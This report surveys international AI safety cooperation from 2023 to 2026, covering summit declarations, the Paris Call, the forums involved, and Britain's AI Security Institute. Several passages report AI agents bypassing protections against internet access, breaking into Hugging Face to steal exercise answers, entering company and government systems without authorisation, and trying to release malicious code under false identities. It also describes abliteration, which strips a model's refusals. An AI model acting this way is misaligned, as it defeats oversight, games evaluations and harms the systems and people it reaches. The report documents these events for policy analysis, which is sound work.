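# International cooperation on AI safety and the role of national governments

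## What governments are trying to agree, and where they meet

Through international cooperation on AI safety, governments are trying to agree on how to test the most capable AI systems, how to report their failures and what limits to set on them. This cooperation took its present shape in November 2023, when Britain invited governments and leading AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. Governments have since taken up the subject at the G7, the G20, the United Nations and a few more technical bodies. They have produced many more texts, but very few are legally binding.

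Most of the leading AI companies are American, and their closest rivals are mostly Chinese, so other governments are negotiating about technology built elsewhere. Britain is unusual among them because, although it has few such companies, it has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Britain also holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

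### What counts as frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, so a chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions generating text, images and audio as examples. The report came out of the Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared evidence base. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

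Frontier AI is hard to define in a rule because the most advanced systems keep changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability and sets no threshold for computing power or for the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. The definition also includes leading specialised models, robots that run on such models, and agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps with little human help. A definition by capability stays useful as the technology advances, but a company can't be sure that it applies to a model until somebody has tested the finished version. A threshold for computing power is easier to check in advance, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power.

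### Why one country cannot contain the risk

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, and the model or its abilities can leave the country where it was made in several ways.

People usually use foreign AI models over the internet. A company in California can serve customers in most of the world from one model, so a flaw in that model reaches all of them at once. The host government can also cut off foreign access. Shortly before the 2026 G7 summit at Evian, the Trump administration stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, SecurityWeek reported. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the admission that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". For a country that depends on foreign models, another government's caution can mean losing access to them.

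Governments cannot easily stop the copying of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and change them. When the developer of a closed model finds a fault, it can change the one version that everybody uses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where the people running the copies install it. No government can recall those copies either. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These results cover one field and a few models, but if the pattern holds more widely, a safeguard on a closed model gives roughly half a year of protection before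 an open-weight model matches its abilities.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without getting the file, through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) classes systematic, unauthorized distillation by outsiders as intellectual property theft, and lists the theft of access credentials by foreign intelligence services as a separate threat. A model's abilities can therefore spread even when its developer and its home government both want to contain them.

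Governments face a familiar collective action problem. In an invented example, ten countries face the same risk, and a country that imposes a safeguard loses 3 units but spares each of the ten, itself included, 1 unit of expected harm. The world gains 10 units for a loss of 3. But a country acting alone loses 3 and gains 1, so on a narrow view of its interests it does nothing, and the other nine reason the same way. If all ten impose the safeguard, each loses 3 and gains 10. Competition makes inaction more tempting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that institutions may favour stronger safeguards and still fear losing ground to others that move faster.

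For some dangers, the benefits don't simply add up as they do in the example. If any one of five models could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, securing four of them may achieve little, since an attacker needs only the fifth. This is a strong reason for governments to cooperate, but also a reason to doubt how much an agreement can do if important countries stay out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls only for somebody to attend to the gaps between national rules, which doesn't necessarily require every country to have the same law. Faster agreement isn't necessarily better, either. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": rules that come too early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

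*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) observes that governments vary widely in their ability to audit and monitor complex AI systems, which leaves some more exposed than others. Qiao and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had institutions in place, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country that doesn't collect incident reports has little to share with others. The sample is small, though, and public documents can make a government look better or worse prepared than it is.

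### The risks that keep appearing in the texts

International texts on frontier AI repeatedly name the same three dangers. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists them. It is the Dutch copy of a text that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026.

One danger is misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Declaration also warns of "cascading systemic risks", where a failure in one place causes failures elsewhere, for instance because many companies and public services rely on the same software.

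The evidence for these risks is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Qiao and colleagues treat both the likelihood of catastrophic loss of control and the conditions that would trigger it as uncertain.

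In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had entered outside systems without authorisation. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) described lawmakers and UN officials pressing for tighter safeguards. An agent with an internet connection can reach a computer abroad about as easily as one in its own country, so a failure at one company can quickly become a problem for another country's government.

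### From a declaration to a treaty

The instruments governments can use to act together on this range roughly from weak to strong. For each, it helps to ask who has a duty and what happens if they ignore it.

A declaration is the weakest form of agreement. Governments endorse shared aims without taking on any legal duty, and a government that does nothing risks some embarrassment at the next meeting. Even the wording can vary between published copies, whereas a treaty has an authentic text that a depositary keeps. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the same text as the Paris Declaration, or nearly the same. It lists six states as signers, while the Dutch copy lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, because the organisers had kept the statement open for new endorsements. The Dutch copy also includes verification,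 the means of checking that others keep their word, among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy omits it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce. It is a little stronger than a declaration when it specifies who will do what, because outsiders can then check whether it has been kept. The penalty for breaking it is bad publicity and perhaps unhappy staff or customers. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) reported that the companies accepting the ten principles included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

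A technical standard is a written specification of how to measure, build or manage something. It is not legally binding by itself. A company that claims to follow a standard but doesn't can lose a certificate or a contract, but regulators can act only where a law relies on the standard. Even a simple standard can be useful. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which grades nuclear events by severity, as a model for classifying AI risks the same way everywhere. Without a shared scale, one government may treat an incident as serious while another considers it routine.

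Mutual recognition of tests goes further, since it commits public authorities to accept each other's results. American and European regulators already do this for many inspections of medicine factories, so manufacturers don't have to be inspected by both. If one side's testing proves poor, the other can stop accepting its results, and companies then have to repeat the tests. For frontier models, this would first require tests that measure the same thing in the same way, a problem the evaluation network of government testing bodies is working on. The Paris Declaration promises findings in a standardised format and a shared public repository, but it contains no promise to accept anyone else's results.

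The strongest instrument is a treaty, which creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. Each state has to pass or apply its own law to control the developers on its territory, because a treaty does not normally bind companies directly. If a state breaks the treaty, the others can demand that it stop, seek reparation or, after a serious breach, suspend their own obligations. They can take that state to an international court only if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

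How much a treaty achieves depends on the institutions that check and enforce it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents, but only the chemical convention has a permanent organisation that inspects factories and can recommend penalties. Under the biological convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Both treaties are binding, but the chemical convention gives a government more reason to trust that a rival is complying.

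### The forums

Each forum can use only some of these instruments, and who has to agree first depends on its membership. In the table, OECD stands for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ISO for the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC for the International Electrotechnical Commission. The evaluation network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has a longer name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

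| Forum | Who belongs | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations; voluntary commitments |
| G7 | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, with the EU taking part | Leaders' statements; voluntary codes for companies |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Statements and principles, by consensus |
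| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income countries | Recommendations; common reporting formats; occasionally decisions that bind members |
| United Nations | 193 states | Resolutions; scientific assessments; treaties; binding Security Council decisions, subject to veto |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join some of its treaties | Recommendations; treaties, including one on AI from 2024 |
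| Standards bodies (ISO, IEC) | National standards organisations, one per country | Technical standards |
| Evaluation network | Government testing bodies; ten founding members, including the US, the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya | Shared test methods; joint tests |

Mutual recognition has no natural home here. Governments usually negotiate it between themselves, often as part of a trade deal.

Britain and France belong to all eight forums. China is in the United Nations, the G20 and the standards bodies and has attended the summits, but it is outside the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe and was not a founder of the evaluation network. The focus of the summits has changed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the Paris meeting of February 2025 as a turn from safety towards "action", which in practice meant getting people to use AI.

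G20 members can agree on shared principles and still carry on much as before. Their innovation ministers met in North Carolina in September 2026 and agreed a statement and a set of "Carolina Principles" on research, commercialisation and trusted adoption, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The United States and China both attended. But Gökkoyun's *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators. At the same meeting, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, backed the United Nations as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

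### Five positions

Governments and their advisers have settled into five broad positions on what to do next.

- Britain wants to build agreement through testing and shared standards, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers AISI's expertise to other countries ahead of a proposed "Manchester Compact" at the G20.
- The American administration prefers national rules and competition, and resists handing authority over its companies to an international body.
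- China and many developing countries would rather work through the United Nations, where every state has a seat.
- The European Union puts binding law first, on the view that companies will not reliably keep promises that no one can enforce.
- Others want to explore a new international institution that could, in the words of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

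## What governments have agreed since 2023

None of the texts governments have adopted at AI summits since 2023 is legally binding. They differ in who signed, how precisely the signers described what they would do, and whether they set a deadline by which outsiders could check whether they had done it.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first AI safety summit for 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, signed the Bletchley Declaration there. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and were especially concerned about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

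The signers promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies guided by it, though these policies could differ between countries. They set no limit on what a model may do and gave no government the right to test one. The only date they set was 2024, when they planned to meet again.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments and the EU, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, backed a more specific plan, under which governments would help test new models before and after release. China was not in that group. Since then, more specific texts have also had fewer signers.

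The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit. The code is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started as G7 chair in 2023 and has since opened to other countries through a "Friends Group". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) gives the group's membership as 57 countries and one region.

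South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three main texts, each with a different set of signers. People often mistake them for a single "Seoul agreement".

- In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed to make their AI safety institutes work together. This led to the evaluation network.
- In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out when a model's risks become severe enough to need special safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and one that escapes human oversight. They intended to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign.
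- In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies, one of them the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. Each framework had to say which risks the company would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The company text is still the most specific in the series, because it had a deadline and described a situation in which a developer must stop. But each company chose its own limit, so two companies could both keep the promise while one accepted a risk that the other had called intolerable.

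In September 2024, outside the summits, the Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in Vilnius. Britain, the United States, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, according to the website of the organisation's secretary general, Alain Berset. The treaty requires states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is deliberately "technology-neutral", so it has no special rules for frontier models, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

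### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the third summit in the series, now called the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

The summit turned away from safety for several reasons. Critics had faulted the first two meetings for leaving too many people out, as Computer Weekly noted, and a summit about using AI offered something to countries that would never build a frontier model. France also wanted investment. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion for AI, Olson wrote in a sceptical column. The Trump administration had also taken office three weeks earlier. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and that governments should put growth ahead of safety. Macron replied that AI needed rules to move forward.

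The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) records participants from more than 100 countries. Its signers wanted AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and to use less energy. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They did not agree on any of the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

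*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes safety as marginal at the summit itself. Participating organisations held their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, which is concerned with the reliability of public information, also found no concrete measures in the summit's statement, so RUSI's complaint may not simply reflect its interest in security.

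China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. According to Human Resources Director's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries on the day, while Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories. The larger figure probably includes organisations, since the EU and the African Union Commission also signed. On either count, the statement had about twice as many supporters as the Bletchley Declaration.

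Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, hosted the fourth meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 as the "AI Impact Summit". The opening of Macron's speech suggests the tone. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he began with a Mumbai street vendor who could not open a bank account ten years earlier and now takes instant digital payments. For many of the governments present, the urgent question was whether their citizens would benefit at all from AI.

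More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. It was the first summit text since Bletchley that all three had endorsed. The signers backed voluntary projects to share AI tools, skills and scientific resources, and left security largely to voluntary measures by industry. They set no limits on models and no deadlines for themselves. America's return to the list of signers is weak evidence of a change in its policy, because a government could endorse the declaration without changing what it does.

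### How safety returned in 2026

Some governments were already moving back towards safety. On 1 April 2026 Macron and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, agreed to work more closely on the safety and security risks of AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). They also agreed to cooperate more within the G7, which France was chairing, and Macron supported Takaichi's wish to hold an AI summit in Japan.

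The G7 leaders met at Evian in June, just after the American government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. The cutoff gave the other members a pressing reason to care about frontier AI. The Paris Call later named the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts it was building on, but did not attribute any particular rule or date to the meeting.

The July incidents did more to change the agenda. Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) relays an account by Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister. According to Barrot, between 9 and 13 July OpenAI models bypassed protections meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. He added that versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems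 without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

Barrot pointed out that both companies had already promised to make their models more secure. He also thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident. Both points weaken the case for relying on company promises alone, although a handful of incidents cannot show how often such failures happen.

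In September, 128 of the 194 statements in the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported.

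Two days later France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes this 2026 meeting as the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea then planned an open debate for September 2025, chaired by its president, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

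The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why this was the Council's business. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, which can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends. France's case grew stronger on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

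The four outside speakers made fairly concrete requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised:

- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for passing on newly found vulnerabilities.
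- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to verify each other's commitments.
- Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, proposed that developers should have to share the full record of what an agent did. He warned against fear-based narratives and against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies or countries.

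The meeting was a briefing, a format for hearing speakers and stating positions. The United States and China, which can each veto a Council resolution, took opposite positions in their responses to France. Barrot, who had called the meeting, nevertheless described it as the first step in an "irreversible" effort to regulate AI internationally. France followed it up within seven weeks.

### The Paris Call's three commitments

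Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that Altman, Amodei and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting text.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government publishes as the Paris Declaration, is the most detailed text that governments and companies have signed together. The signers "commit" or "agree" to do some things, but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" that others matter, which does not require them to act.

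**A common evaluation framework.** Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a shared way of testing frontier models and managing their risks. If the framework worked, a cyber test in London and another in Tokyo would measure the same thing, and each government could use the other's result. Common standards and tools "would" support the framework, but the signers don't say who will write or pay for them. They recognise that the evaluation network can help, but don't give it a new mandate or a budget.

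The shared public repository of test results is one of the easier promises to check, since it will either exist or not. But it covers only "non-sensitive findings". If a test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, other governments badly need to know, but the testers have good reason not to publish the details. Governments could solve this problem by agreeing to exchange sensitive results privately, but the first commitment doesn't include such an agreement.

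The strongest wording is on accountability. The signers "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. But these standards are only the ones that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. A country with no standards for frontier models has nothing to comply with, and two countries could follow very different rules and both keep the promise.

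Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their commitment to outside testing is much looser. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so unless national law settles the matter, the developer probably will. A company that has never let outsiders test its models before release could argue that refusing is its existing practice.

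The signers could have listed the kinds of model that always need an outside test and still left some flexibility for the rest. Some flexibility is reasonable because a minor update to a translation model doesn't need the same scrutiny as a new agent that can find software vulnerabilities, and a rule that treated them alike would waste the time of scarce testers.

The promise on shutdowns is firmer. Developers commit to building mechanisms that can stop their models, including during training and internal use. After July this was an obvious gap to fill, because a model can do damage before release. The promise is limited to operations "within their control", so it doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. For those models, the developers only acknowledge the danger that people could remove safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which means altering a model's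 parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. They don't say who should pay or which country's courts should hear the case.

**Information sharing and early warning.** All three groups say they are committed to sharing information, and they call rapid alert systems "essential". Their wording on specifics is weaker. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents consistently and promptly telling each other about serious ones. This covers cyber incidents, failures of control and "precursor signals" (signs that serious harm may be coming). They have not agreed to set up a joint body to handle such reports, only that there is value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

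In the Call, governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who have reasonable grounds to worry about a systemic risk. This may prove to be one of the more useful parts of the Call, because it specifies who must act and gives governments a source of information that doesn't depend on a company's willingness to report.

Suppose a signatory company discovers during training that its new model can escape from a test environment. The company must have a way to shut the model down, although the Call does not specify when to use it. It must disclose the risk, but the Call sets no deadline and does not specify whether to tell a regulator, other companies or the public. It must let independent evaluators examine the model, but only where appropriate. It has recognised the value of warning others quickly but has not promised to do so. If managers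 keep quiet, a worried employee should be able to go to a government, if that government has set up a channel for such reports.

The Call only partly reflects the requests made at the Security Council. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident, but the Call states only a shared interest in aligning classifications. It reduces Amodei's request for verification to a single word in a list of urgent priorities, and it doesn't include Delangue's proposal for mandatory records of what agents did.

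The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits. It also sets no deadlines and no penalty for breaking a promise. It is weaker on limits and dates than the company commitments from Seoul, under which developers had to name an intolerable risk and publish a framework by the next summit. It is stronger on incidents and on models that a company is still using only internally. The events of the summer had drawn attention to both subjects.

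### Why the lists of signers differ

The first reports of the Paris Call and the list that the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November named six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next morning, the Government of the Netherlands published a list of nine, which added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

Late endorsements, which the organisers allowed, are the most likely explanation. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published on the afternoon of the meeting, reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had joined the discussion and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, but it did not mention signing anything. The Dutch page dates all nine signatures to 9 November, so it doesn't show who joined later. News reports written on the evening of 10 November still listed six signatures.

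The lists of companies also differ, and late endorsements can't explain that. Canada lists ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan, while the Dutch page lists nine and omits Sakana. Canada also lists four civil society organisations, among them Bengio's LawZero, which the Dutch list omits. The two texts differ in wording only in the mention of verification, where the host's own copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), matches the Dutch one.

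### The texts side by side

The table includes the Evian and Security Council meetings for completeness, and "took part" means that a country attended. It also includes the Council of Europe treaty for comparison.

| Text or meeting | Signers or participants | Legally binding? | Deadline | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | None for action | Signed | Signed | Signed |
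| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | None | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | No | Safety frameworks by the Paris summit | Companies only | Companies only | Companies only |
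| Council of Europe AI treaty, September 2024 | Open to members and some other states | Yes, for states that ratify it once it is in force | No deadline specific to frontier AI | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries on the day, plus organisations | No | None | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | No | None | Signed | Signed | Signed |
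| G7 meeting at Evian, June 2026 | G7 members and the EU | No | None carried into the Paris Call | Took part | Not a member | Took part |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September 2026 | Council members and invited speakers | No | None | Took part | Took part | Took part |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six states at first, then nine; nine or ten companies | No | None | Took part in the meeting but did not sign | Did not sign | Signed, according to the Dutch list |

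## Britain's approach of testing models and brokering standards

Since 2023 Britain has built a government team that can examine frontier models, but it has not passed a law on how companies must develop or release them. Ministers argue that a state should understand the technology before regulating it, and that other governments will listen to a country whose own experts have tested the models.

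### The case for testing first

A government that can't test an AI model has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. A law alone would not solve this, because a regulator without its own experts would not understand the safety reports it had to judge.

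Testing by agreement can also start much sooner than testing required by law. The British government first proposed its online safety law in April 2019, Parliament passed it in October 2023, and the first main duties on companies took effect in March 2025. Developers can release and replace several generations of frontier models in six years. A narrower law on frontier AI might pass faster, but ministers would still have to decide which tests to require, and testing methods are changing quickly.

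In remarks that Computer Weekly published, Narayan said the institute lets the government understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", and that working with developers means finding and fixing vulnerabilities before a system is widely used. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. That count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed, but a fix made before release protects people years before a new law could.

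A tester with no power to punish may also learn more. Pilots are more willing to report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme than to an official who could take away their licence, and a company's engineers may be more open with visiting scientists than with inspectors. But aviation also has a regulator, so the comparison supports confidential testing more than it supports going without a law.

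The diplomatic case rests on Britain's position between larger powers. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He cited Britain's alliance with the United States, its ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute has skilled staff and belongs to neither AI superpower.

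Britain can also gain influence by making tools that others choose to use. The institute publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which several other national institutes use, including the American one. Governments that test with the same software can compare their methods more easily, even without a treaty.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million and recruited researchers from companies and universities. At the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The leading companies backed a testing plan at the summit, but within months the Commons science committee was worried by reports that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. Computer Weekly quoted the committee's chair, Greg Clark, as saying that the next government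 should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators proved to lack the powers they needed.

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government refused to sign the Paris AI Action Summit's statement, which it considered too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The government said it agreed with much of the statement, and it signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States, which had also refused to sign.

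Three days after the summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The change signalled a narrower focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This focus is consistent with the government's complaint that the summit declaration contained little about national security.

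Britain cited weak language on security when it refused to sign in Paris, but a year later it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which had the same weakness. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits. Two summits are too few to establish a motive, and Britain may have signed in New Delhi because that text committed its signers to less.

Burnham's speech at the UN put him further from Washington. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". But Britain did not sign the Finnish-led Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that week, although *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Burnham was under pressure at home to support it. An honest broker may have good reason not to sign one side's declaration before the talks start. Britain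 did sign the Paris Call in November, which asked for less.

On 30 November Burnham took questions from the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question the prime minister. He gave Sunak credit for founding the institute and called it a "global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute had just sent him a letter about AI systems that help build their successors, a danger he wants the Manchester Compact to address.

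### What the institute can see and what it can require

The AI Security Institute is a government research organisation. According to its website, it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though the minister for AI now works from the Cabinet Office. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it recruits them on lower salaries than the private sector pays.

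Bloomberg describes the UK AI Security Institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had put another £500 million behind AI, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. It's unclear how much of the £500 million will go to testing, because it also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement doesn't give a breakdown.

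The institute works with the companies under voluntary agreements, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, a developer can let the institute's staff try to make it do dangerous things. Some tests require a version with its safeguards removed, because the safeguards may block answers, such as those about pathogens, that the model is able to give. The staff then report their findings to the company, which decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as it is.

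The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about safety.

The institute's lack of legal power to delay a launch may be its most important limitation. If its staff found a way round a model's safeguards two days before launch, and the company thought the weakness was minor, the staff could argue with the company and warn ministers, who could telephone the chief executive. But none of them could order the company to wait, and it would break no law by going ahead.

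Dependence on goodwill could also affect what the testers are willing to say, because an institute that needs an invitation to examine the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. There is no evidence that the British testers have softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if they had.

### Canada, the United States and other partners

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar institutes, often with British help. Britain has its own agreements with some of them, separate from the evaluation network they share.

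Britain and Canada first agreed to work together on the science of AI safety in May 2024. They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026 and set out three areas of work in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026):

- **Standards.** They will develop interoperable standards for AI security, meaning standards that work together even if they are not identical, so that each country can recognise good practice in the other.
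- **Information.** They will share more of what they know about the risks, and will use the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the two countries plus the United States, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reports.
- **Technical work.** Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

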